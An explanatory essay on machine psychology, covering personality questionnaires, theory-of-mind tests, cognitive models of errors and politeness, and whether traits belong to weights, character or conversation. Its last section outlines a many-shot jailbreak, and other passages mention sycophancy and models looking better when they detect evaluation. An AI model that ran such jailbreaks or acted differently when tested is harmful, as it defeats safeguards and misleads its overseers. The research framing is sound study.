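- To measure risk-taking, they asked how many of 32 cards a model would turn over when good cards earn points and bad cards lose them.
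- To measure bias, they asked models to pair words such as "good" and "bad" with the names of different social groups.
- To measure honesty, they compared a model's confidence in its answers with how often it was right, and with its confidence when it reviewed the same answers.
- To measure sycophancy, they checked whether a model changed its answer to a moral dilemma after hearing that the user disagreed.

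Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of these, 52% went in the direction that studies of people would suggest, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The larger models did somewhat better. Across all links, significant or not, Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched the human direction 64% of the time, GPT-4o 68% and Qwen3 235B 82%, but only Qwen's result was clearly better than chance.

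Han and colleagues also told the models to be agreeable. The questionnaire answers made it easy to detect which models had received this instruction, but sycophancy was only a weak and inconsistent indicator. An instruction to show self-control also changed the questionnaire answers but had no reliable effect on risk-taking.

The comparison with people is a little unfair, because human questionnaires often predict behaviour in a single laboratory task only weakly. A considerate person might also keep her view of a moral dilemma when someone disagrees, so it isn't obvious that an agreeable model should give in. The study also left out reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Still, a questionnaire is a poor safety test if a model can describe itself as cautious and then gamble. Rewriting the items may not fix this, because *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument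 Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found a gap between self-report and behaviour with a questionnaire made for language models.

### Answering as a particular person

Human traits show up much more clearly when a model answers on behalf of someone else. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (Hsu, Chou and Chen, 2026) used seven questionnaires that 272 Taiwanese university students had completed, covering 16 traits and states, including empathy, loneliness and satisfaction with life. The researchers gave a model one student's answers to one questionnaire and asked it to complete the others as that student would. They then compared how the 16 measures correlated in the models' answers with how they correlated among the students.

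The 14 models tested were versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 with between half a billion and 14 billion weights. The larger models reproduced the human pattern of correlations between traits, but with stronger correlations. For the post-trained Qwen with 14 billion weights, they were about 1.5 times as strong as the students', so two traits with a correlation of 0.3 among the students would have one of roughly 0.45 in the model's answers. In the smallest models, the correlations were weaker than the students'. Random error in the students' answers would make the human correlations look weaker than they are, but correcting for this didn't remove the exaggeration in the larger models.

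To test whether this structure also exists inside the models, the researchers gave each model invented profiles in which one trait was very high or very low, and recorded the difference in its activations as a direction for that trait. If loneliness and life satisfaction are opposites in people, their directions should be opposite too. The researchers then compared the directions with the human correlations across all 16 measures, where 1 would be a perfect match. The match was 0.66 for the post-trained Qwen with 14 billion weights and 0.37 for the post-trained Llama with 8 billion. It never exceeded 0.14 in models that had only been pretrained.

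But the 14-billion-weight Qwen without post-training also exaggerated the human correlations, even though its directions barely matched them. So a model doesn't seem to need this internal arrangement, at least as measured here, to produce human-like answers. Researchers could also read some information about a student's other traits from a model's activations as it answered, but this doesn't show that the model used that information. Hsu and colleagues got mixed results when they steered the models along the trait directions, and they say they haven't shown that the directions produce the answers.

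*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) also has models answer as particular people, using newer models such as DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.5 Plus. In many conditions, the items of a Big Five test grouped together in the same way for the simulated people as for the real ones. In others, they did so only after the researchers dropped a few items. Many of the dropped items were reversed, including four from agreeableness, so the old problem with reversed items partly remains.

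These studies measure what a model has learned about how traits correlate in people. A novelist who knows that anxious people are often lonely can write a convincing anxious character without being anxious herself. The results are good evidence that models represent the Big Five as facts about people, but not that any model is neurotic.

### Theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe and want, and to use this to explain and predict what they do. It is a useful contrast with personality because researchers test it by performance instead of self-report. In a standard task, a character sees a closed bag that is labelled "chocolate" but contains popcorn, and the child or model has to say what the character thinks is inside. A child or model that tracks only what is in the bag will answer "popcorn" instead of "chocolate".

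Recent models often match or outperform people on stories like this. Michal Kosinski reported some of the most striking successes in 2024, but Tomer Ullman had shown in 2023 that trivial changes, such as making the bag transparent, could make models fail. A model that still says the character expects chocolate when she can see the popcorn has probably learned how such stories usually end. Success on the standard stories therefore shows that a model can solve familiar problems, but not how it solves them.

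*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2025) argues that a theory of mind has to be an actual theory, a causal model of how mental states produce behaviour. It should therefore be coherent, apply across different situations and give consistent results whether one reasons from mental states to actions or from actions to mental states. The paper doesn't require it to resemble the human version.

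Their first task concerned a man called Jason, who stands next to a closed box, about 50 steps from a covered basket. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. Jason has beliefs about what is in each one, which may be wrong, and he likes at least one of the fruits. GPT-4o had to predict which container he would open. If Jason is sensible, he will walk to the basket only when he thinks the box contains nothing but fruit he dislikes. The researchers tried all 243 combinations of contents, beliefs and desires, and compared GPT-4o's predictions with several simple formulas. The formula that combined beliefs, desires and effort matched the predictions better than those that left out any of these. On this task, GPT-4o appeared to reason about Jason much as people do.

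The researchers then changed the setting to a film festival. Genres replace fruits, and waiting replaces walking, with one film starting in 5 minutes and another in 90. Every situation in the fruit task has an exact counterpart in the film task, so if GPT-4o used one general theory, its predictions in the two settings should have matched closely. The correlation was only 0.48. When Muchovej and colleagues asked GPT-4o to infer mental states from actions, the correlation between the settings was 0.78 for beliefs but only 0.18 for desires.

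They also checked whether GPT-4o's answers were consistent with each other. Suppose that it is given a scenario in which Jason walks to the basket, and it infers that he dislikes apples. If a researcher then tells it that Jason dislikes apples, with everything else the same, it should predict that he walks to the basket. The inference doesn't have to be correct, as long as the model predicts the same action from it. GPT-4o fell short even on this lenient test.

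Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's predictions and inferences are unrelated. That seems a little strong, because people may not be perfectly consistent either, and the study gives no human scores for comparison. The two settings also aren't fully equivalent, since someone might walk 50 steps for an orange but refuse to wait an hour and a half for a film. But neither point easily explains a correlation of 0.18 for desires, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to rely on the model to understand people in unfamiliar situations.

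The researchers tested GPT-4o in November 2024, and later models do better on at least some tasks. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models and people play games that required predicting an opponent. In one game, the player was an employee who decided whether to work or shirk, while an employer decided whether to inspect. The employer was a computer program that adapted to the player over 150 rounds. GPT-5 did about as well as the human players, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 did worse. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adjusted its depth of reasoning to suit more sophisticated opponents and outperformed people.

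Higher scores in these games don't always mean better mind-reading. Sohail and colleagues also told some models to predict the employer's choice before making their own. This raised Gemini's average payoff from 14.2 to 22.4, even though its predictions were worse than guessing. Groups that switched more often between working and shirking tended to earn more, so Gemini may just have become harder to exploit. GPT-4.1 improved too, and its predictions were better than chance, so prediction is a more likely explanation for its gain than for Gemini's. The data were collected between August and October 2025, so the results don't cover models released in 2026. The researchers also didn't repeat Muchovej and colleagues' consistency tests, which GPT-5 might still fail.

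### Designing tests for models

Someone designing a better test has to ask how else a model could have passed. Nicolas Yax and Palminteri, in *The Motivation and Methods for Machine Psychology* (2026), propose a Bayesian framework for this that makes no assumptions about what kind of system is being studied. Bayes' rule is

P(hypothesis | result) ∝ P(result | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis)

so our confidence in a hypothesis after a test depends on how confident we were before, and on how likely the result would be if the hypothesis were true.

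To use invented numbers, suppose we think a model is equally likely to track characters' beliefs or to have memorised how these stories go. On a famous story, a model that tracks beliefs might pass 95% of the time and one that has memorised the answer 90%. A pass then raises our confidence that the model tracks beliefs from 50% to only 51%. On a new story with an unusual twist, the figures might be 90% and 30%, and a pass would raise our confidence to 75%. A young child's pass on the famous story is much better evidence than a model's, because she hasn't read hundreds of discussions of it.

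Failures also need careful interpretation, because a model can fail a test of an ability it has. *A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation* emphasises auxiliary factors, which affect performance but aren't part of the ability being tested. In people, these include attention, motivation and the limits of working memory, which psychologists know a good deal about. For a model, the wording and layout of the question might matter more, and researchers know much less about their effects.

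Yax and Palminteri also recommend thinking about a model's umwelt, a term from biology for the world as an animal perceives it. For a language model, it means how the model takes in the world and acts on it. This affects which explanations of its behaviour are plausible and which tasks make sense. For example, a model receives words as tokens, so failing to count the letters in a word is weak evidence that it can't count. Converting a task into text can also make it easier. In Sohail and colleagues' games, the prompt listed earlier choices, whereas human players had to remember them.

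Contamination occurs when test items, or discussions of them, appear in a model's training text. Researchers can reduce it by choosing recent tests or inventing new ones. Peereboom and colleagues' test of dark traits came out in December 2021, after the training data ended for two of their three models. Sohail and colleagues replaced rock, paper and scissors with the letters J, Q and Z, because models have habits in the ordinary version of the game. Han and colleagues argue that contamination matters less for their study, since training on text about a questionnaire doesn't teach a model to behave in line with its answers.

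Prompt wording is harder to control because there are so many ways to ask a question. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* reviews earlier findings that models refuse to answer standard human scales nearly 30% of the time, and that translating an item can change the score by 5–20%. Models also present themselves up to 1.2 standard deviations more favourably as they answer more items, apparently because they detect that they are being evaluated. Researchers therefore need to vary a test's wording, order and language and report how much the results change. Hsu and colleagues did some of this by removing the questionnaires' names from their prompts, and one model's answers still followed the human pattern.

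The 2023 proposal for an "LLM psychology" uses a case from animal research to argue for experiments suited to models. The primatologist Frans de Waal recalled that researchers found other primates to be excellent at recognising faces of their own kind. Scientists had previously thought humans were uniquely good at recognising faces, but they had mostly tested the animals on human faces. Similarly, a quiz given to a model that has only been through pretraining may reveal more about how the model predicts a page of quiz questions will continue than about its knowledge of the subject.

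A test suited to models would start from what they are trained to do and use methods that are possible only with models, such as rerunning the same conversation with one detail changed. If a model advises a panicked, stranded user to break the law, a researcher can try a calmer tone, a less remote location or a less serious crime, and see which change makes the model refuse. Hagendorff and colleagues include such experiments in machine psychology, along with ones that change what a model sees during training.

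### Which human constructs carry over?

Personality questionnaires are the clearest failure. Their scores mostly reflect how models use the response scale, and they rarely predict behaviour. Models may still have stable dispositions. Sycophancy and overconfidence are useful for describing models, and researchers can measure both from what a model does. But in Han and colleagues' study, a model's Big Five scores were little help in predicting either one.

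Other constructs apply to models in a changed form. The Big Five are part of what models have learned about people, which helps predict how a model will play a character. Models seem to have some of the abilities that make up theory of mind without others, though these abilities usually occur together in people. GPT-4o predicted Jason's actions well but couldn't reliably infer a desire from an action, so "has theory of mind" is probably too coarse a description. Degrees of belief have worked best so far, at least in the strongest models, because estimates from some of a model's answers predicted its decisions in a different task.

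These failures are a reason to look for constructs specific to models, but they don't show what those constructs are. Psychologists arrived at the Big Five largely by studying which descriptions of people go together, and researchers could do the same with the behaviour of models. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) begins this work with 50 models and 45 human questionnaires. A single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the differences between the models' scores. It could be a real disposition with no equivalent in people, a preference for one end of the scale, or an effect of training models to give answers that people approve of. To find out, researchers would have to balance the wording of the items and check whether models at opposite ends of this dimension also behave differently when nobody is asking them about themselves.

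## What does cognitive science add between behaviour and circuits?

Even if the dimension that separates those 50 models turns out to be a real disposition, it won't explain how any one of them arrives at an answer. Cognitive scientists explain that with cognitive models, which are mathematical or computational descriptions of the representations and steps a system uses to do a task. The account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku combines a rough estimate with an exact last digit is one example. A good cognitive model predicts what the system will do and gives researchers something to look for inside the network.

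### Prediction and repair

Budding and Zednik (2024) argue in *Does Explainable AI Need Cognitive Models?* that trusting an AI system requires both prediction and control, and that most methods of explaining AI systems provide only one of them. In one of their examples, a bank shouldn't trust a program that scores loan applicants if it can't predict whether the program will treat women and men equally. In another, a carmaker shouldn't trust a self-driving car's vision system if nobody would know what to change when it failed to notice cyclists.

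Top-down methods start from behaviour, as psychologists usually do. One of them, LIME, makes small changes to an input, records how the output changes and fits a simple formula to the results. For a picture of a cat, the formula might give a large weight to the pointy ears. The formula can predict how the system will classify slightly altered versions of the picture. But nothing in it has to correspond to a part of the network, so an engineer who wants to repair the system doesn't know which part to change.

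Bottom-up methods start from a network's parts, as neuroscience does with the brain. A researcher might find a unit that responds to pointy ears and then switch it off. But the unit might play no part in recognising cats, and the network's overall behaviour depends on how thousands of units interact.

Budding and Zednik think cognitive models can provide both prediction and control, because a cognitive model has to reproduce the behaviour and its parts have to correspond to something in the network. One of their examples concerns in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt without any change to its weights. Elhage and colleagues studied a very small network with this ability and found components they called induction heads. When a token reappears in a text, an induction head finds the token that followed it last time and makes that token more likely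 to come next. If a text has already mentioned Edward Tolman, for example, the next "Edward" makes "Tolman" more likely. The researchers also found induction heads in a full language model, and disabling these heads made in-context learning much worse.

The contrast between the two kinds of method is slightly overstated. Someone who knows only how a model behaves can still control it to some extent by changing the prompt or the training data, but they can't choose what to change inside the network.

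Ku and colleagues have collected methods from cognitive science that could help researchers develop cognitive models of language models. Many of these methods need only the language model's answers.

### Predicting errors from the training objective

Clark's nutcracker is a bird that buries thousands of seeds a year and finds them months later. It does better on spatial memory tests than the scrub jay, a related bird that depends much less on stored food. Someone who knew only what problem each bird has to solve could have predicted this. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) apply the same reasoning to language models in *Embers of Autoregression*. Because language models are trained mainly to predict text, McCoy and colleagues expected them to do better when the correct answer is likely text, even on tasks where its likelihood shouldn't matter.

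They tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models. According to Ku and colleagues, GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17% of the time when it was 29. The number 30 is much more common in text. Because larger numbers might also be harder to count to, McCoy and colleagues compared common numbers with their neighbours on both sides, which kept the average size the same. The models still did much better on the common numbers.

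Another task used a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of likely sentences but only 13% of unlikely sequences of words. A person who can decode one message can decode any other by the same steps. Both models spelled over 99% of words correctly in a separate test, so their difficulty wasn't with spelling.

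Bayes' rule explains why likelihood should matter. A model that isn't certain of the answer has to combine the evidence in the prompt with how common each possible answer is in general, which is called its prior probability. To use invented numbers, suppose a list contains 29 letters, and the model's imperfect counting favours 29 over 30 by 4 to 1. Suppose also that 30 is nine times as common as 29. The odds of 30 against 29 are then

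(9 : 1) × (1 : 4) = 9 : 4

so a model that picks the more probable answer will say 30 and be wrong. If the list had contained 30 letters, the prior would have supported the right answer, and even poor counting would have been good enough. Better counting reduces the problem without changing the prior. If the evidence favoured 29 by 99 to 1, the odds would be 9 to 99, and 29 would win easily. McCoy and colleagues don't claim that a model calculates a prior and combines it with the evidence in separate steps. They claim only that it should behave roughly as if it did.

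This reasoning also predicts which mistakes a model will make. The researchers changed one word in ordinary sentences to produce odd ones, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", and encoded them with the cipher. Both models wrote the ordinary version more often than the correct one, changing "owl" to "own" and "otters" to "others". With a shift of 10, which is rare on the internet, GPT-4 was much less able to decode the message and sometimes wrote a famous passage instead, such as the beginning of Hamlet's "To be or not to be". We would expect this when the evidence is so weak that the prior determines almost all of the output.

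One kind of mistake fits this pattern less well. In a message about a decision, GPT-4 wrote "decryption", which is rarer than "decision". The instructions had mentioned ciphers, so the model seems to have mixed them up with the message.

The most convincing comparison is between encoding and decoding with a shift of 13, which are the same operation because the alphabet has 26 letters. GPT-4 got 51% of likely sentences right when decoding gibberish into English, but only 21% when encoding English into gibberish. This difference is hard to explain by the difficulty of the operation, but it makes sense if GPT-4 is worse at producing unlikely text.

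In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models strings of random letters and asked which shift had produced each one. The strings contained no evidence for one shift over another, so a model's preferences reflected its prior. Every model favoured some shifts over others, in its own pattern. Cheng and colleagues treat the prior as a summary of the model's behaviour and don't assume that the network stores it anywhere.

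### Do newer models make the same mistakes?

OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that the model performed much better than earlier models but was still affected by probability. It decoded 92% of the most likely sentences and 47% of the least likely.

For o1, the difference between common and rare tasks had mostly disappeared, but this was partly because the tests had become too easy. GPT-4 had put 80% of lists into alphabetical order correctly and only 32% into reverse alphabetical order. On similar lists, o1 did about equally well in both directions, but when every word began with the same letter, it did substantially better in alphabetical order. It was almost perfect at forming acronyms from either the first or the second letters of words, but it used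 far more reasoning tokens for the second letters. Psychologists similarly use reaction times to detect difficulties that don't show up as mistakes.

Nobody seems to have repeated these tests on the strongest models of 2025 and 2026. Many of them can write and run a short program to decode a cipher, and the old differences in accuracy would probably vanish when they do. But there are still signs of a similar effect in other settings. *Rashid* (2026) used a substitution cipher to disguise Hindi, Telugu, Turkish and French texts, and the model consistently guessed that the original language was English. Its limited success at translation came mainly from using the word meanings and examples in its prompt, without decoding the text.

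McCoy and colleagues' approach has an impressive record for a theory that starts from one fact about training, but it doesn't describe how GPT-4 counts. Many different procedures could be unreliable enough to let the prior influence the answer, so the theory gives a researcher examining the network's internals only a vague idea of what to look for.

### What mistakes suggest about representations

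Someone who briefly sees a red square and a blue circle may later remember a red circle. Psychologists call this mistake an illusory conjunction. It is easier to explain if the mind uses one code for red in every red object and another for circle in every circle, and so has to keep track of which colour belongs with which shape. If it instead had a single code for "red square" and another for "blue circle", there would be no separate "red" to attach to the wrong shape. Keeping track gets harder when the mind processes many objects at once and the objects share features.

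Declan Campbell and colleagues tested vision-language models, which process images as well as text, for the same weakness. The models made similar mistakes when they described several objects in a scene, and Ku and colleagues report that the error rate depended on how much the objects' features could interfere with each other. The visual search for a green L fits this explanation, because some of the distractors are also green and others are also Ls. The researchers also asked models to find a green dot among red ones. According to Princeton's article, GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this equally well however many red dots there were, so the models don't simply do badly with crowded pictures.

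People can tell at a glance how many objects they see if there are only a few, but they have to count larger groups one by one. Vision-language models show a similar limit, which would make sense if they process the whole image at once.

These results suggest that the models share representations of colour and shape between objects. Sharing is useful because a system that represents "purple" and "triangle" separately can describe a purple triangle even if it has never seen one. Researchers can therefore look for a pattern for "red" that is the same for squares and circles, and another that connects it to the right object. The behavioural results don't show which components do this, as the Princeton article acknowledges. The models are also from 2024 or earlier, and a newer one might avoid the problem by examining parts of an image in turn.

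Errors can also show that a researcher has blamed the wrong ability. Some models fail the theory-of-mind task with popcorn in a transparent bag. Keller and Eisenmann describe a study by Pi and colleagues (2025), who found that many of these models' errors came from not working out that someone looking at a transparent bag can see what is in it, rather than from an inability to track what the character believes. When the researchers spelled this out, many of the errors disappeared. An engineer trying to improve such a model should therefore work on its knowledge of ordinary objects before its understanding of beliefs.

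Ku and colleagues also recommend methods that don't depend on mistakes. Psychologists ask people how similar pairs of colours are and use the ratings to draw a map, with similar colours close together. People's ratings produce the colour wheel, and so do GPT-4's. GPT-3, like people, rated musical notes an octave apart as more similar than some notes closer in pitch. The models learned this largely from text, which shows that text contains a surprising amount of information about what people see and hear. But a model could reproduce human ratings without using the same map for other tasks.

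Word associations can reveal attitudes that a model has learned not to state. When researchers asked GPT-4 directly whether women are bad managers, it warned against stereotypes. When they asked it to match words with the names Julia and Ben, it often gave "home" and "wedding" to Julia and "office" and "salary" to Ben. Ku and colleagues say that these associations also affect the models' decisions.

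### Fitting a model of politeness

A third approach takes a cognitive model that psychologists have already tested on people and fits it to a language model's choices. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) does this with a model of polite speech (Yoon and colleagues, 2020).

Suppose a friend asks what you thought of her cake, and you would give it one star out of five. You could call it terrible, which is informative but unkind, or amazing, which is kind but false. People who want to be both honest and kind often say something indirect, such as "not amazing". In Yoon's theory, the speaker weighs three goals:

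total value = *a* × informativeness + *b* × kindness + *c* × self-presentation

Informativeness is the logarithm of the probability that the listener works out your real opinion. Kindness is the number of stars she will think you gave. Self-presentation is how well the remark conveys the balance between honesty and kindness you want her to see in you. The numbers *a*, *b* and *c* represent how much each goal matters. You are more likely to choose a remark with a higher total value, and another number sets how consistently you choose the best one.

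Consider an invented example with only the first two goals. Suppose "terrible" gives your friend an 80% chance of working out your opinion and leads her to expect 1.2 stars, while "not amazing" gives her a 30% chance and leads her to expect 2.2 stars. With *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.2, "terrible" is worth 0.06 and "not amazing" −0.52, so "terrible" is the better choice. With *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 0.6, the values are 0.63 and 0.84, so "not amazing" is better. Someone who saw many of your choices could therefore estimate how much you care about each goal.

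Murthy and colleagues gave models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI similar stories, with ratings from one to five stars and eight possible remarks. In a separate question, they asked each model whether a remark was true of a given rating, because we can't infer much about a speaker's goals from "not amazing" without knowing what the speaker takes it to mean. They then estimated the goals that best explained each model's choices.

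Models with a small reasoning budget leaned more towards appearing informative than models that didn't reason. A larger budget made little further difference. Reasoning may not be the whole cause, because the Google and OpenAI comparisons were between different models, such as GPT-4o and o4-mini. Instructions to be informative or to make the listener feel good shifted the estimates for models in the expected directions, and by more than similar instructions shift the estimates for people.

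The researchers also used the method to look for sycophancy. They expected a sycophantic model to give a lot of weight to appearing kind and little to being kind or informative. They found this pattern when they told models to make someone feel good. This is encouraging, but the evidence would be more persuasive if the pattern also appeared in models accidentally trained to flatter people, and if it predicted flattery in other conversations.

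Murthy and colleagues checked their estimates on choices they had set aside. The average squared error was 0.03, compared with 0.06 for randomly chosen values. This test is fairly easy to pass, and it shows only that the estimates capture something about the choices, not that these three goals explain the choices better than, say, a general preference for certain words would. Smolin and Wilder set a harder test by fitting a degree of belief on some tasks and using it to predict decisions in a different one.

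The method may be most useful for following a model through training. Murthy and colleagues fitted the politeness model repeatedly while they trained versions of Qwen and Llama on human or artificial feedback. The largest changes came in the first quarter of this training, and the starting model seemed to matter more than the choice of feedback. A developer who wants a more honest model might therefore need to consider its earlier training as well as the feedback.

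### What these methods have explained

Lampinen, a researcher who came to AI from cognitive science, describes some of the results in *How cognitive science can contribute to AI*. One concerns why language models learn in context. Researchers had previously produced this ability by designing special training tasks, so it was surprising that it also emerged from training on ordinary text.

Lampinen's colleague Stephanie Chan suspected that two well-known properties of language lead models to learn in context. First, most words are rare, and there are too many rare words and phrases to memorise easily. Second, language is bursty, meaning that a word that appears once in a document is likely to appear there again. A model can therefore predict rare words it hasn't memorised by using what it has just read. Chan built artificial datasets in which she could vary these properties and trained models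 on them from scratch. The two properties together were enough to produce in-context learning.

This result fits well with the discovery of induction heads, which are one way for a network to reuse what it has read. Chan's experiments explain why training favours a model that does this. The explanation has much stronger support than a merely plausible story about training would, because Chan changed the training data and observed what happened.

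Lampinen has also found that learning to predict explanations in words let AI agents learn some tasks they couldn't learn from rewards alone. True statements that weren't relevant to the task didn't help, so the extra text alone wasn't responsible. When the rewards were consistent with more than one rule, different explanations led the agents to generalise differently.

Lampinen thinks cognitive science has been more useful to AI for its methods, such as careful controls, than for its discoveries about how humans think. But some of the discoveries have been useful too. Psychologists had found that thinking out loud makes people worse at recognising faces, learning artificial grammars and learning categories that have exceptions. Liu and colleagues used those findings to choose tasks for AI models, and found that written reasoning made the models worse at them too.

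### Many procedures, one behaviour

The main objection to all of this is that many procedures can produce the same behaviour, as they do in barn owls and gerbils. Budding and Zednik raise this objection against top-down methods in general. They say that an explanation in terms of pointy ears may fit every answer a system gives and still be false.

In their example, a network adds 2, 3 and 4. It might first add 2 and 3 to get 5, 3 and 4 to get 7, or 2 and 4 to get 6. The total is always 9, so no number of correct answers could show which order it uses. The order matters to anyone who wants to change the network, because trying to alter the 5 will do nothing if the network never calculates a 5.

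Behaviour can sometimes narrow down how a system works, especially when the system makes mistakes. Illusory conjunctions, in which a system pairs one object's colour with another's shape, count against a separate code for every combination of colour and shape, even though such a code would work well for most pictures. But as models improve, they make fewer mistakes, so their behaviour provides less evidence about how they work.

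The usual reply is that researchers can look inside the network. If they find a 5 in its activations, and tests of causal abstraction show that the network uses it to reach the total, they have good reason to prefer the first procedure. The objection is therefore less serious for language models than it was for theories of human memory. But none of the three approaches is complete by Budding and Zednik's standard, because each uses a model's behaviour or training to form hypotheses that researchers still have to check against the network.

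That check can also mislead. Lampinen reports that networks often represent simple or common features more strongly than complex or rare ones, even when both matter equally to the computation. Many standard methods treat the strongest signals as the most important, so a researcher could find only part of a procedure and mistake it for the whole. Lampinen also found that simplified versions of a network can match it on familiar inputs but behave differently on unfamiliar ones.

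Researchers also need to think of the right procedure before they can check for it. Three numbers can be added in only a few ways, but Budding and Zednik doubt that anyone could list all the plausible procedures for something like predicting the next word. They suggest borrowing candidates from engineering, as psychologists have often done by proposing that the mind uses an algorithm that already worked on a computer. Murthy and colleagues borrowed theirs from studies of people, and acknowledge that informativeness, kindness and self-presentation may not be the goals that best describe a language model. If other goals describe it better, the politeness model will still produce a number for each of these three, and a search of the network for something corresponding to "kindness" may find nothing.

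## Whose psychology is it: the network's, the character's or the conversation's?

To estimate how much a model cares about being kind, Murthy and colleagues combined its choices across many stories, as if a single speaker had made them all. This assumption is safe with people, because a person has one brain, takes part in roughly one conversation at a time and remembers it afterwards. But a developer can run the same weights in thousands of conversations at once, and what a user writes in one of them usually has no effect on the rest. The same weights can also generate lines for a pirate, a saint or a medieval monk who thinks the sun goes round the earth. Before we ask whether a model is kind, or what it believes about the sun, we have to decide whether we mean the network, the character or the conversation.

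### Four candidates

| Candidate | What it is | A stable belief or trait would be one that... |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | The file of numbers that training produces | shows up whichever character the model plays |
| The Assistant | The character that developers train the model to present | the Assistant keeps from one conversation to the next, even if other characters lack it |
| A running instance | One process on particular machines, with the text it is working on | lasts as long as the process does |
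| A thread | One conversation, held together by its record, whichever machines produce the replies | persists through that conversation, even if a new conversation starts without it |

GPT-4's tendency to decode a message into text that is more likely than the correct answer is probably a trait of the weights, because we have no reason to expect it to disappear when the model plays a pirate. Refusing to help someone poison a reservoir is a trait of the Assistant, since the same weights can write a convincing poisoner in a novel. If a user mentions that she is vegetarian and the model plans her meals accordingly, the belief about her diet belongs to that conversation, since the same weights may be planning meals with meat in another.

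It is harder to find a use for the running instance. A provider can send successive replies in one conversation to different machines, and each machine may handle many conversations at once. None of them has to keep information about the user's diet between replies, because that information is in the record of the conversation.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, a manuscript first posted in November 2025, Chalmers describes the systems we talk to as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the belief, whether or not it really has the belief. Chalmers attributes these states to the thread, a virtual entity bound to the memory of one conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares this entity to an online shopping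 cart. Amazon's cart runs on machines around the world, but we still consider it real because shoppers can put things in it and find them there later.

*On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) calls the search for the interlocutor's physical location a dead end, and argues that philosophers will eventually have to decide whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs. For a psychologist, though, choosing between the network, the character and the conversation is useful because it determines which observations to combine. Smolin and Wilder found that a model can reach different beliefs from the same evidence in two conversations. If those beliefs belong to conversation threads, their average may not describe any thread, just as the average opinion of 400 people may be one that nobody holds.

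Traits are harder to attribute to the thread. Suppose a user switches to a different model halfway through a conversation, as some services allow. The thread still contains what the first model learned about her diet, but the new model's replies may be blunter or more cautious.

### Simulators and role play

An older view treats the Assistant as one character among many. "Simulators" (2022), a LessWrong essay by janus, describes a language model as a simulator and the characters in its text as simulacra. The simulator is something like the laws of physics, which determine what happens to a woman who trips on the stairs but don't want her to fall. Similarly, the network determines what a character writes next without wanting anything itself.

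Murray Shanahan describes models in terms of role play, and says that a model may play "a whole distribution of characters" at once instead of a single fixed one. In an example he and two co-authors published in 2023, a user asks a model to think of an object and tries to guess it with yes-or-no questions. A person would choose an object at the start, but the model may not have chosen anything. When the user gives up, the model names an object that fits its earlier answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the model may name a different object that fits equally well.

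On this account, a character has a definite belief only to the extent that the conversation has ruled out the alternatives, so a model playing a guessing game has not settled on an object at the start. But a reasoning model can write down its choice before the game begins, which makes the choice part of the conversation. Post-training also rules out many characters before the user types anything, so the Assistant may be much more definite than the simulator view suggests.

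### Kulveit's three layers

In *A Three-Layer Model of LLM Psychology*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit (2024) gives the trained character its own layer. He drew on long experience of talking to models, particularly Claude, and wrote the post with a version of Claude as his writing partner. He describes his account as a rough sketch, closer to psychology than to neuroscience.

The surface layer consists of near-reflexes, like saying "you too" to a waiter who has told you to enjoy your meal. In a model, these include stock refusals, safety disclaimers and remarks such as "That's an interesting point". They come quickly and in much the same words each time, and sometimes something like a joke about violence sets them off by mistake. A user can often get past them by giving more context or discussing whether the response was appropriate.

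The character layer has stable traits, intentions and typical ways of approaching a problem. Kulveit compares it to Gandalf in *The Lord of the Rings*, who is very unlikely to announce near the end of the story that magic is superstition and Gondor should industrialise. The character stays consistent mainly because uncharacteristic behaviour is improbable, and it needs no effort to stay in role. It resists requests to act differently, and when it complies, the result tends to seem artificial or playful.

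The predictive ground layer is the machinery that predicts text of every kind, from political speeches to the output of a computer terminal. When someone talks to Claude, this layer models the user as well as Claude. Kulveit thinks the layer doesn't have values the way a character does.

The layers usually agree, so Kulveit looks for cases where they come apart:

- A user writes that life seems pointless, and the model recommends seeking help. When she explains that she is interested in the philosophical question, the character layer takes over from the reflex and discusses it with her.
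- An attacker fills a very long prompt with invented dialogue in which an AI answers harmful questions, then adds a real one. The pattern in the prompt can become strong enough for the ground layer to override the character.
- A model writes a touching story about a robot learning to love. Asked whether AI can have feelings, it abruptly begins with "As an AI language model". Kulveit calls such a change of tone a seam between layers.

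This scheme helps decide what counts as a trait. A concern that survives a long discussion is better evidence about the character than a disclaimer that disappears once the user gives some context. Kulveit also observes that Claude is still recognisable when it plays Socrates. If so, some of the Assistant's traits carry over into its other roles, which is hard to explain if the Assistant is just one more simulacrum.

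Kulveit admits that nobody has tools to verify a model like this, and that the boundaries between layers blur in practice. Someone who can assign any response to a layer after seeing it hasn't predicted anything. The surface layer looks easiest to test because a reflex should depend on particular words, so rewording a joke without changing its meaning should often prevent the disclaimer. It is much less clear how behaviour alone could separate the character from the ground layer. Kulveit worries that the ground layer might come to understand its own situation and influence what the character notices, and that safety tests that only question the character would then miss this.

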